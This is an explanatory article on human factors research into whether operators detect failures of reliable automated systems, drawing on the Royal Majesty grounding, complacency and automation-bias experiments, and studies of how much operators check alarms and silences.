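# How a system's reliability affects whether its operators detect its failures, and what awareness of its unreliability changes

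## What does it mean to supervise a system that sometimes fails?

Employers and regulators expect the people who supervise an automated system to notice when it fails. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, ships' officers supervise navigation systems, and a growing number of office workers supervise AI models. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have worried for decades that the better a system works, the less reason people have to watch it, and the less likely they may be to catch the rare case it gets wrong.

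In 1983, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why it is awkward to have people supervise automation. As *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) retells her argument, designers bring in an automatic controller because it does the job more reliably or more cheaply than a person, then ask the person to make sure it is working. The supervisor also needs to be skilled to know what to look for.

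### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Her officers thought she was about 17 miles from where she grounded. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the error in position to a loose cable.

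The ship used GPS to find her position. About 52 minutes after she left port, the GPS antenna cable separated enough to cut off the satellite signal, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating her position from the last known position, her speed and her compass heading. These estimates did not account for wind or current. The autopilot's software did not check for the change of mode, so it kept steering by the estimates as if they were satellite positions, while wind and sea from the east-northeast pushed the ship off her track. She ran aground 34 hours after leaving port.

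Researchers would call the officer on watch the *operator*, the person who supervises an automated system and answers for the result. The wrong positions were an *automation failure*, a case where the system misses an event, raises a false alarm or gives wrong advice. *Raw information* means the gauges, images, documents or data an operator can use to check the system's output. An *independent check* means using information other than the system's output to see whether the output is right.

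The crew's precautions failed because they were not independent of the GPS receiver. On the master's orders, the officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the receiver, so the plots were bound to agree with the electronic map. An alarm meant to warn of bad GPS data had the same defect. It sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver had fallen back on dead reckoning, using the same speed and compass inputs as the autopilot, the two positions could hardly differ.

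The crew could have checked the GPS against Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system that showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The navigator and the chief officer testified that they compared the two from time to time. The chief officer said that at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last evening he had found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because at about 18:45 he mistook a buoy on radar for the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, when it was probably one marking a wreck about 17 miles west of there. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The second officer, who had the watch when the ship grounded, said it was not his practice to check the GPS against Loran-C.

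An operator can have evidence that contradicts the system and explain it away. Without the officer's asking, lookouts reported red lights where none should have been visible, and later blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports and did nothing. He never saw the next buoy in the traffic lane but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track and he thought that perhaps the radar had not reflected the buoy.

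The NTSB suggested that, after three and a half years of good service from the GPS, the experienced officers may have believed they no longer needed a second source of position. In support it cited research by Mosier, Skitka and Heers; it cited the 1993 flight-simulation experiment of Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh only for the broader point that people are poor monitors of automated systems. The suggestion about the GPS's good record is plausible, but it remains a guess about what the officers were thinking. The agency also identified other causes. The cruise line had not trained its officers properly in the system. The receiver did signal its change of mode, but only with a one-second chirp and a few small letters on a screen in the chart room, away from the main console, and the installer had never connected the external alarm. The depth alarm was set to zero, where it could not sound;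 at its usual setting of 3 metres it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The Royal Majesty accident alone cannot show how much the GPS's good record contributed. That would take experiments that vary a system's reliability while keeping other conditions the same.

### What a reliability figure leaves out

*Reliability* is the share of a stated set of cases that a system handles correctly. It depends on which cases are counted. The ship's navigation system had been highly reliable over three and a half years, but not over the hours after the cable came loose, and the officers could not tell from the long-run figure whether it was working at any given hour.

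A single figure also mixes up different sorts of mistake. Take a system that watches for a dangerous event, and suppose that the event is present in 2% of cases. The system raises an alarm in 90% of the cases where the event is present (its hit rate) and in 10% of the cases where it is absent (its false-alarm rate). Over 1,000 cases this gives:

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event present | 18 | 2 | 20 |
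| Event absent | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The system is right in 18 + 882 = 900 cases, so its reliability is 90%. But an operator needs to know how far to believe a given alarm or silence. That is the *predictive value*, the chance that an alarm is true (positive predictive value) or that silence is justified (negative predictive value). Of the 116 alarms, only 18 are true, so the positive predictive value is about 15.5%, far below the system's reliability. Of the 884 silences, 882 are justified, so the negative predictive value is about 99.8%, well above it.

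Most of the gap arises because the event is rare. If *p* is the share of cases with an event, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the positive predictive value is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is small, even a modest false-alarm rate applies to so many harmless cases that false alarms far outnumber true ones. If the same system were used where events occur in 20% of cases, its overall reliability would still be 90%, but about 69% of its alarms would be true. In the original setting, a system that never raised an alarm would be right in 98% of cases but would miss every event.

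Researchers therefore distinguish *compliance*, which is acting when the system raises an alarm, from *reliance*, which is not acting when there is no alarm. In the example, reliance is nearly always justified and unquestioning compliance is nearly always a mistake, but an operator who knows only that the system is "90% reliable" has no basis for treating the two differently.

In the same table, each missed event takes far more checks to find than each false alarm. Suppose that a check always reveals the truth. The operator has to check all 116 alarms to find the 98 false ones, and all 884 silent cases to find the two missed events, or 442 cases per event. An operator who checks every alarm but no silent cases will catch 98 of the system's 100 mistakes, a *failure detection rate* (the share of automation failures that the operator notices) of 98%, but will still miss both of the dangerous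 events that the system missed. Whether the 884 checks are worth making depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed event does.

### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers mostly use two terms to describe operators' failure to check a system. *Complacency* is monitoring a system less than some standard requires, so that the operator misses failures or notices them late. *Automation bias* is using a system's output instead of searching for information oneself. It leads to *omission errors*, in which the operator fails to act because the system raised no alert, and *commission errors*, in which the operator acts on the system's wrong advice.

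The term "complacency" developed in connection with monitoring a process that mostly runs itself, and "automation bias" in connection with taking advice from a decision aid. In their 2010 review of research on both, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two overlap because attention fails in much the same way in each. A person may make a commission error because he never looked at the raw information, or because he looked at it without taking it in, and either would count as complacency if the task were monitoring. The overlap doesn't extend to someone who reads and understands the contrary evidence but decides that the machine must be right, because looking more would not have helped him. The second officer, who did not see the buoy, is close to an example of this.

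The Royal Majesty's officers showed both complacency and automation bias. They did not monitor the receiver's mode, and they relied on the map display instead of buoys and lights. They made an omission error by doing nothing when the position alarm stayed silent, and a commission error by continuing to navigate by the false position. In their case, complacency and automation bias do not seem to be separate conditions.

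Some researchers would rather drop the word complacency altogether. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one. They complained that it substitutes one label for another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. After an accident, for example, an investigator can say that the crew missed a change of mode because they were complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is that they missed it. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that the field focus less on inferred states of mind and more on the characteristics of performance. The term also raises a question of fairness, since it can move from journals into inquests and court cases, where it becomes an accusation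 against whoever was on watch.

Researchers who work with such constructs replied that a large body of experiments supports them. Researchers can measure these constructs through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and can distinguish them from performance itself, so the constructs need not be circular. They were mainly defending trust, mental workload and situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on around one), and their defence does not automatically justify complacency as a construct.

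If the concept of complacency can be defended, it has to be defined by what operators do. An experimenter can count how often an operator opens the display that holds the raw information and compare the count with a standard fixed in advance. The claim that an operator was complacent can then turn out to be false, because the operator may check as often as the standard requires and still miss the failure. On this reading, the critics are right about much of the way people use the word, but the experiments can survive the criticism if they measure checking instead of inferring it from the miss. The standard is the weak point, because "less than required" means little until somebody says how much monitoring is required and why, and people often use the term without specifying either.

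### From reliability to detection

The worry about reliable systems amounts to a causal chain:

actual reliability → perceived reliability → trust → checking → detection

*Perceived reliability* is the operator's estimate of how often the system is right, and *calibration* is how closely that estimate matches the truth. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will help the operator reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the operator has something to lose. Two people with the same estimate, say that a system is right 95% of the time, may still differ in how much they trust it and how willing they are to leave it unmonitored. Trust is supposed to reduce checking, and less checking is supposed to mean that operators detect fewer failures.

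Any of these links may be weak. Perceived reliability depends on what the operator happens to have seen, and a system that seldom fails provides little evidence. Researchers use the term *first-failure effect* for the tendency to handle a system's first failure worse than later ones. The GPS on the Royal Majesty had given trouble before, but usually with an erratic radar map and an alarm. The officers had learned to recognise failures by such signs, and this one was silent. Even when operators do check, they may not detect the failure, as happened with the hourly plots.

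A mediator is a step through which a cause produces its effect. Writers on automation often use the term loosely when they say that reliability, or awareness of unreliability, "mediates" detection. Reliability is the cause here and detection is the effect, so the candidate mediators are perceived reliability and checking, with trust between them. If an experiment shows that operators of a more reliable system miss more of its failures, it establishes that reliability affects detection, but not that the effect ran through belief or checking. Rare failures also give operators less practice in recognising them, which could lower detection even among people who check diligently and hold accurate beliefs. To show mediation, a study would have to measure the steps in between, and preferably change one of them while holding the system fixed.

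Telling operators that a system is unreliable should lower their estimate of its reliability without changing how reliable it actually is. If a lower estimate leads them to check more, and checking more helps them catch failures, detection should improve. Telling them when and why the system fails may instead leave their overall estimate unchanged and affect only where they look. An officer on the Royal Majesty could have believed, correctly, that GPS was almost always right. If he had also known that the position alarm was useless once the receiver fell back on dead reckoning, he would still have had a reason to walk into the chart room and read the Loran-C.

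## Do people miss more failures when the system is more reliable?

Experimenters have mostly changed how reliable a system is and counted how many of its failures people catch, without testing the steps in between. The most cited of these experiments ran on a desktop computer in the early 1990s. Its main result was that people missed more failures when a system's reliability stayed the same from one period to the next, and only when they had other work to do. Later writers tend to cite it as evidence for a different claim, that people miss more failures as a system gets more reliable.

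### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested 40 people in two experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). An earlier technical report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

Each person did three flight tasks at once. They used a joystick to hold a drifting target in the centre of a window, and they switched pumps on and off to keep the fuel in two tanks at a set level. The third task was to watch four temperature and pressure gauges, which software also monitored. The pointers normally wavered around the middle of the scale, but sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, one shifted away from the middle. Usually the software detected the shift, lit a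 red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the shifted pointer and press the right key before the fault cleared by itself.

Therefore, in every failure the system did nothing when it should have acted. The experiment is about reliance and has no bearing on how people treat false alarms.

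Half of the people in the constant-reliability condition had software that caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5%), and the other half had software that caught nine (56.25%). (Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the lower figure as 52%, which doesn't match nine out of 16.) In the variable-reliability condition, the software switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, or twelve blocks. The experimenters turned the software off for the last two blocks to imitate a complete breakdown.

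The two groups detected similar shares of failures in the first block, where the difference was not statistically significant, but the difference was significant in every later block. People with variable reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the failures, while people with constant reliability stayed low. The averages were 82% with variable reliability and 33% with constant reliability. Both groups reacted equally fast and did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so neglect of those tasks does not explain why people with variable reliability caught more failures.

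The experimenters had predicted this pattern from the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on what she called premature cognitive commitment. Langer proposed that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that this view hardens each time the device behaves the same way when they encounter it again. The view would have less chance to harden if the system changed every ten minutes. The two groups separated gradually, which fits this account but would fit others too. For example, someone who had just sat through ten minutes with seven failures might stay on guard during the next ten.

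Within the constant condition, people with the 87.5% system and people with the 56.25% system did not differ significantly in how many failures they caught. Parasuraman and colleagues found this somewhat surprising and concluded that the absolute level of reliability had made no difference within the range they studied. The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. If the 24 people were split evenly, each of the two constant groups had only about six members, and a comparison of groups that small can easily miss a real difference. The experiment therefore does not show whether a more reliable system leads people to miss more failures.

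In the second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or variable. Evidently they could see the failures and could generally keep watching a machine for half an hour. They had trouble when they had to divide their attention between the gauges and other work. In a 1997 review of the field, Parasuraman and Riley listed workload, along with reliability and consistency, among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation.

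The instructions must also have contributed. The experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because software would handle the gauges. They also told them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. A participant who neglected the gauges was therefore partly following instructions. Everyone heard the same instructions, so they don't undermine the comparison between groups, but they make 33% a poor guide to how badly people monitor in general.

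### Experiments that change only the level

Other experimenters have compared constant levels of reliability directly, and most report that detection gets worse as reliability rises. May and colleagues (1993) found that people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but even with quite unreliable automation they caught a smaller share of faults than people who did the whole monitoring task by hand. In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the experiment comparing constant with variable reliability, adding trust ratings and eye tracking. Reviewers count their results among the evidence that highly reliable systems encourage complacency. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots at three levels of reliability and reported more complacency when reliability was constantly high, even after 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation. They defined complacency as the inability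 to detect a malfunction, so their result is about detection rather than attitude.

*Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012) offers the most informative comparison of reliability levels because it tested four. Its 65 engineering students did a newer version of the same three tasks for half an hour. Instead of software that repaired faults, they had an alarm that lit up when a gauge went wrong, and they had to find and reset the gauge themselves. Four groups had alarms that never lit without cause and differed only in how many of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block they missed. A fifth group had no alarm. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

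| Reliability of the alarm | Faults the alarm missed, per 10 minutes | Share of these that people caught | Faults missed by both, per 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 5 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 75% | 4 | 71% | 1.2 |
| 87.5% | 2 | 58% | 0.8 |
| 93.75% | 1 | 51% | 0.5 |

The share of failures that people caught fell with each increase in reliability, from about 75% to 51%, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. One reason may be that each of the 13 people with the most reliable alarm met only three failures in the whole experiment, so each could only catch none, a third, two thirds or all of them. All experiments on very reliable systems have this problem, because such systems rarely fail. The steady decline across the four groups makes it more likely that the effect is real, but this experiment alone would not establish it.

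People with the most reliable alarm caught the smallest share of its failures, but it failed so rarely that fewer faults got past both person and alarm, as the last column of the table shows. Onnasch and colleagues complained that most earlier experimenters had scored the operator alone, although an alarm is meant to share the work. When they scored person and alarm together, every group with an alarm did better than the group without one, and by the last ten minutes the four alarm groups no longer differed significantly. They also cited a 2007 meta-analysis of 22 studies, in which Wickens and Dixon found that the joint performance of people and automation rose linearly with the automation's reliability. Below about 70% reliability, people did worse with the automation than without it.

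People seem to miss a larger share of the failures of a more reliable system, but they usually miss fewer in total. For someone choosing between two systems that will go on working as they did in testing, the total matters more, which favours the more reliable one. The share matters more when a system can break down in a way that testing did not reveal, because once a system has broken down, as the GPS did on the Royal Majesty, the chance that somebody will notice is what counts.

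### Waiting for a single failure

Even an autopilot that was 87.5% reliable, missing two faults in sixteen, would not stay in service. Participants also meet a failure every five minutes, while a ship's officer may not have seen one for months. Some experimenters have therefore let the system fail only once.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) did this with the same family of flight tasks. When people also had the other tasks to do, only about half noticed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it late in a half-hour session than early. Psychologists call this decline a vigilance decrement: people tend to get worse at detecting a rare event the longer they watch for it.

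In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) report two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers tested whether people would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Monitoring was worse when the system was more reliable, and it was severely impaired at realistic levels of reliability. It also got worse as people gained experience with the system, and was worse on displays that took more thought to read.

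They also measured trust, and found that it rose and monitoring fell as reliability increased. Bailey's (2004) doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to cover the same two studies. Bailey adds that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, were worse monitors overall.

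This is what one would expect if reliability affects detection through trust, but it does not show that it does, because reliability could raise trust and separately make failures harder to notice. The finding about individuals is more helpful because it concerns differences between people, but people who trust automation may also differ in diligence, skill or how they divide their attention. The link also does not appear in every experiment. In a later one with an updated version of the three-task simulation, people monitored worse with a 90% reliable system than with a 50% reliable one, but trust seemed to have little influence on their performance.

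Researchers have also examined whether people miss more failures of reliable systems because their minds wander more. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports that mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was, although it did affect how engaged people were in the task.

### Rare failures are harder to notice

In nearly all of these comparisons, the more reliable system gives people fewer failures to detect, and people are worse at detecting rare things than common ones, even when there is no machine to trust. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for tools, as a laboratory version of airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. If the same thing happens with system failures, detection will fall as reliability rises, and an experimenter may attribute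 this to complacency when rarity would be enough to explain it.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of how people pick out faint signals, shows how this can happen to somebody who is doing nothing wrong. Suppose that each glance at a gauge gives a slightly noisy impression of how far the pointer has moved. On a scale where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the impressions average 0 when all is well and 3 when there is a fault. Let *q* be the share of glances at which a fault is present, and suppose that missing a fault and reporting one that isn't there are equally bad. The person then makes the fewest mistakes by reporting a fault only when the impression is stronger than

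1.5 + ln((1 − *q*)/*q*) / 3

If faults are present at 5% of glances, this cut-off is about 2.5 and the person catches 70% of the faults he looks at. At 1%, the cut-off rises to about 3.0 and he catches 49%. He looks just as often and sees just as well in both cases, but he requires stronger evidence before reporting a fault when faults are rarer. He is right to do so, because otherwise most of his reports would be mistaken.

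The example treats a miss as no worse than a false report, which would be unrealistic in a cockpit. If misses are worse, the operator's cut-off for reporting a fault is lower whether faults are rare or common, but he still catches a smaller share of them when they are rare.

Rarity and belief partly overlap as explanations. The person in the example sets his cut-off by how often he expects a fault, and expecting few faults is much the same as thinking the system reliable. In the example, though, this belief does not lead him to check less. Operators can also miss rare failures whatever they believe about the system, because they have had little practice at recognising them.

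The comparison with manual control has the same problem. In these simulations, a person watching the gauges without automation has to find 16 faults in every block, while a person with automation has to find only seven or two. This difference in frequency could also have contributed to May and colleagues' finding that people with unreliable automation still did worse than people with none.

Parasuraman and colleagues argued that the frequency of failures could not explain their 1993 result, because people who met seven failures in every block did no better than people who met two. Their groups were small, so this is weak evidence. The design gives a better reason to think that the difference between constant and variable reliability was real, because the two conditions were matched for frequency overall. Over the ten blocks with automation, people with constant high reliability met 20 failures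 and people with constant low reliability met 70, an average of 45. People with variable reliability also met 45.

The other reason comes from the last two blocks. Once the software was off, everybody had the same 16 faults to find. People who had worked with constant reliability improved, as expected when faults become common, but they still did not reach the level of the others. The current number of faults can't explain that difference, so it must have come from the earlier blocks.

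There is no equally good answer about the effect of the level of reliability. A fair test would vary reliability while keeping the number of failures fixed. Software that is 87.5% reliable would fail seven times in ten minutes if 56 faults occurred instead of 16, which matches the number of failures for software that is 56.25% reliable with 16 faults. Even this comparison would be imperfect, because people using the more reliable software would see 49 red warning lights and the others only nine, so their tasks would be very different. Another approach, which at least one team has tried, is to give everyone the same system with the same failures and change only what they are told to expect.

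Whether people missed a failure because they trusted the system or because failures were rare matters a good deal for choosing a remedy, though it may not matter to an employer who only wants to know whether staff will catch the next one. If trust made people stop looking, lowering it should help. If they looked but did not recognise what they saw, they need practice with failures, which an experimenter or trainer can provide by staging some.

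### Professionals and practice

Most participants in these experiments were students or other people with no experience of the job, who worked for an hour or two with a program they had never seen. However, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that pointed out when two aircraft were going to pass too close to each other. When the aid missed one of these conflicts, the controllers were less likely to notice it than when they worked without the aid. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) reported complacency in general aviation pilots who were qualified to fly on instruments. These results show that professionals can rely on automation too heavily to catch its failures, but they compare automation with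 no automation, so they don't show whether a pilot or controller would catch more of the failures of a less reliable system.

Practice with a particular system, as distinct from practice at the job, may make people worse at monitoring. In the 1993 experiment, people with constant reliability were still missing most failures after more than an hour and a half with the software. Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring declined with experience. People who use a system that almost never fails spend most of their time finding nothing wrong, so they get little practice at detecting failures. Onnasch and colleagues, however, found that the combined performance of person and alarm improved over half an hour, with alarms that missed between one and five faults every ten minutes. Their participants were still learning the tasks, and even those with the best alarm met a failure every ten minutes.

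Few studies have observed professionals using a real system in normal service. *Understanding Is Key* did so with railway signallers supervising automation on the job. The main difference between signallers who intervened often and those who rarely did was how well they understood the automation, while how reliable or competent they thought it was mattered less. Those who understood it better and had more faith in it were more content to leave it running unmonitored. The researchers concluded that their results only partly reproduced the laboratory findings, and suggested that trust in a real system may differ from trust in a simulated one.

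That is a fair warning about the laboratory work, but the signallers' study can't show whether people miss more failures when a system is more reliable. The researchers compared people using an existing system and did not vary its reliability. They also measured how often signallers intervened. A signaller who seldom intervenes may be complacent, or may know the system well enough to tell when it needs no help, and only a count of missed failures could distinguish the two.

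### Systems that do more of the work

People may stop watching a system because it is reliable or because it does more of the job. Researchers call how much of the job a system does its *degree* of automation. At a low degree, a system gathers or highlights information, and at a higher degree, it recommends a decision or carries it out. The alarm that Onnasch and colleagues used had a lower degree of automation than the 1993 software, which repaired the faults it found.

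In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. Higher degrees of automation improved performance and reduced workload when the automation worked, but made performance worse when it failed. Performance during failures suffered most when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. How hard a highly reliable system is to supervise may therefore depend on how much it leaves for the operator to do, and a result from one kind of system can't be assumed to apply to another.

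Designers sometimes add a simple aid to help people supervise a more powerful one. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested this in simulated air traffic control, where the simple aid highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict. It concluded that having both aids could help when the more powerful one failed and the highlighting still worked. When the highlighting failed too, people were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had come to depend on the highlighting to show them where to look. The officers of the Royal Majesty were similarly misled by their hourly plots.

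## Does a reliable system stop people from checking for themselves?

An experimenter who only counts missed failures can't tell whether people stopped looking at the raw information or looked and didn't recognise the fault. Some researchers have put the raw information behind a mouse click or on a second screen so that they can record every independent check. Their experiments show that people check less when they have better reason to believe a system, both when it raises an alarm and when it doesn't, and that people can open readings that contradict the system and still do what it recommends.

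### How checking changes with reliability

*Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation by Schuler (2024), pooled experiments in which people could follow a system, ignore it or check it. Schuler and a colleague searched six databases for work published between 1996 and mid-2021 and screened 20,485 records. They kept experiments in which people did at least two tasks at once, with help from an imperfect system that reported whether something was present or absent. Twenty-two papers described such experiments and gave enough figures to work out how often the system was right and how people responded to it.

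Some papers recorded whether people had looked at the raw information before responding, and others recorded only whether they agreed with the system. Schuler analysed the two measures separately because agreement is a poor measure of carelessness. Someone who checks every case will still agree more often with a more reliable system, because it is right more often.

He then fitted a line to each type of response, allowing for the fact that results from the same paper tend to resemble each other. The slope of the line is the change in the response, in percentage points, for each point of predictive value (the chance that an alarm is true or a silence justified). For a rise of ten points, the slopes give these changes:

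| Response | Slope | Change per 10 points | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following an alarm unchecked | .74 | +7.4 points | 12 |
| Checking an alarm | −.52 | −5.2 points | 3 |
| Accepting a silence unchecked | .89 | +8.9 points | 9 |
| Checking a silence | −.90 | −9.0 points | 2 |

If the share of true alarms rose from 50% to 90%, for example, the share of alarms people follow without checking would rise by about 30 percentage points, and the share they check would fall by about 21. The slopes for checking are much less certain than those for unchecked responses because they come from very few papers. Checking seemed to fall faster for silences than for alarms, but the evidence is weak because the difference was only marginally significant (*p* = .08) and one of the two slopes comes from two papers.

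If the difference is real, it may arise because operators who doubt an alarm can ignore it without checking, while those who doubt a silence can do little except check, since acting at random would be pointless. The slopes fit this explanation. For silences, unchecked acceptance rises by almost exactly as much as checking falls. For alarms, unchecked compliance rises by more than checking falls, which suggests that people also ignore fewer alarms as more of them are true.

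Gérard and Manzey (2010) found a starker contrast between alarms and silences, which they attributed to people's wish to avoid missing an event. In Schuler's account of the experiment, people followed about 25% fewer alarms without checking when the share of correct alarms fell from 90% to 70%. Their unchecked acceptance of silences dropped by the same amount when the share of correct silences fell only from 98% to 93%. But percentage points may be the wrong scale for comparing these changes. The share of wrong alarms tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of wrong silences rose 3.5-fold, from 2% to 7%. Measured by these ratios, people reacted about equally to the two changes.

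Overall reliability, the single figure a manufacturer might quote, did not predict checking in Schuler's meta-analysis. He attributed this to having only two papers to analyze. Another likely reason is that experimenters often change predictive value by changing how common the event is. When events are more common, an alarm is more likely to be right and a silence is more likely to be wrong. People then check fewer alarms and more silences, which can leave the total amount of checking unchanged.

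An experiment by Du and colleagues (2020), which Schuler reanalysed, avoids this problem. Sixty students each worked with two versions of a system that looked for threats in pictures. One was right in 74% of cases and the other in 90%, and threats were equally common with both. The more reliable version's alarms were correct more often (78%, against 54%), and so were its silences (97%, against 92%). Averaged over the session, the students checked about 69% of the less reliable version's alarms and 45% of the more reliable version's. They checked about 42% of the less reliable version's silences and 22% of the more reliable version's.

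This is good evidence that a more reliable system leads people to check less. The same people used both versions, and they decided whether to look before they saw the pictures, so the difficulty of recognising a rare failure can't explain the difference. However, the experimenters had given everyone some figures on the system's accuracy, so the result doesn't show how much people would have noticed on their own.

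### Ignoring alarms instead of checking them

The relationship between a system's reliability and how often operators check for themselves can't be linear over the whole range. If only one alarm in ten is true, an operator may stop checking because he has started ignoring alarms altogether. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied this in four experiments with 256 people. Participants did several tasks in a simulated chemical plant, and an alarm helped them with one of these, a quality check. Each experiment had five conditions, in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. The researchers set these percentages by varying how often something went wrong. As a result, when the share of true alarms rose, the share of the alarm's silences in which nothing was wrong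 fell from 98% to 41%.

Earlier research had described two ways people deal with alarms they cannot check. Some respond to all of them or to none, which researchers call extreme responding. Others respond to about the same share of alarms as they believe to be true, which is called probability matching. People who match probabilities are right less often than they could be. If 70% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random 70% of them, they are right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. If they responded to every alarm, they would be right in 70%.

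In the first experiment, people had no way to check. When half of the alarms or fewer were true, most people adopted one of two strategies, both of which left many alarms unanswered. In the second experiment, people could check the raw data, though this took time away from another task, and they ignored far fewer alarms. This improvement persisted in the third experiment, where checking took more effort. In the fourth, people had an additional task and, according to Schuler's summary, went back to ignoring alarms.

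People also seem to respond less rigidly to alarms when they can check the raw data. Bliss (2003) reviewed several of his own experiments, in which between half and three quarters of the alarms were true. No more than 12% of people treated every alarm the same way when they could check, compared with up to 52% when they could not. But Wiczorek and Manzey point out in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that operators who have lost trust in the alarms may check every one, which is safe but reduces productivity.

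Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most when half of the alarms were true, because an alarm then leaves the most doubt, and to check less as that share rose or fell. According to Schuler, checking did rise and then fall in the third and fourth experiments, but it peaked when 30% of alarms were true. So a more reliable system can lead people to check more if the less reliable one was so bad that they ignored it.

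### What happened when people checked less

Schuler's own experiment tracked people's checking over time and how many decisions they got right. He assigned 125 students to five conditions of 25 and had them act as drone operators for 100 ten-second trials. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target and had to report any person who appeared in four surveillance pictures. At the start of each trial, a system indicated whether there was a threat. To check, people had to leave the joystick task and switch to the screen with the pictures, which were always accurate. Schuler didn't tell them how accurate the system was, but they found out after each trial whether they had been right.

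In every condition, the system caught 80% of threats and raised a false alarm in 40% of harmless trials. The conditions differed only in how often threats appeared, from 10% to 50% of trials. The table compares the first 25 trials with the last 25.

| True alarms | Alarms checked | Correct decisions after an alarm | Justified silences | Silences checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 66% → 59% | 73% → 86% | 96% | 50% → 33% |
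| 33% | 63% → 54% | 72% → 76% | 92% | 53% → 37% |
| 46% | 85% → 65% | 86% → 76% | 87% | 81% → 66% |
| 57% | 65% → 40% | 78% → 70% | 82% | 53% → 31% |
| 67% | 65% → 44% | 83% → 78% | 75% | 66% → 55% |

People in all five conditions checked less over time. Those whose alarms were true 46% of the time checked much more than everyone else. Schuler suggests this may be because they could not tell whether the system was any good. Predictive value had only a marginal effect on how often people checked alarms, but a clear effect on how often they checked when there was no alarm.

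Overall accuracy would have been misleading here. The system was right in 70% of cases in the condition with the most threats and 62% in the condition with the fewest. Yet in the last quarter, people with the 70% system checked more often when it was silent (55% of the time against 33%). They had good reason to, because a threat was present in one in four of those cases.

Less checking did not always mean more mistakes. When 18% of alarms were true, people's decisions improved even as they checked less, because they learned to ignore alarms. The share they ignored without checking rose from 8% at the start to 36% at the end, and they were usually right because most alarms were false. In the three conditions with the most believable alarms, checking fell by 20 to 25 percentage points, and correct decisions after an alarm fell by 5 to 10 points. Accuracy fell by less than checking because a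 person who follows an alarm without checking is still right whenever the alarm is true.

The same figures give a rough idea of how well the checks worked. If every check had led to the right answer, people would have made 73% to 90% correct decisions, depending on the condition, given how often they checked, followed and ignored alarms in the last quarter. They actually scored three to five percentage points lower, so checking nearly always worked in this task, where it meant looking for a human figure in four pictures.

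### Valid information that people did not use

People may also miss failures when they know that they have better information than the system's. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended what to do. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that there were 80 students, half of whom had the computer. The researchers told both groups that the ordinary instruments were 100% reliable, and told the students with the computer that it was highly reliable but not infallible.

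Those students missed 41% of the events the computer failed to point out. They also made commission errors when the instruments contradicted the computer. People without the computer did better at monitoring, so the instruments were evidently readable. Doubt about which source to believe is unlikely to explain the misses, because the students knew the instruments could not be wrong.

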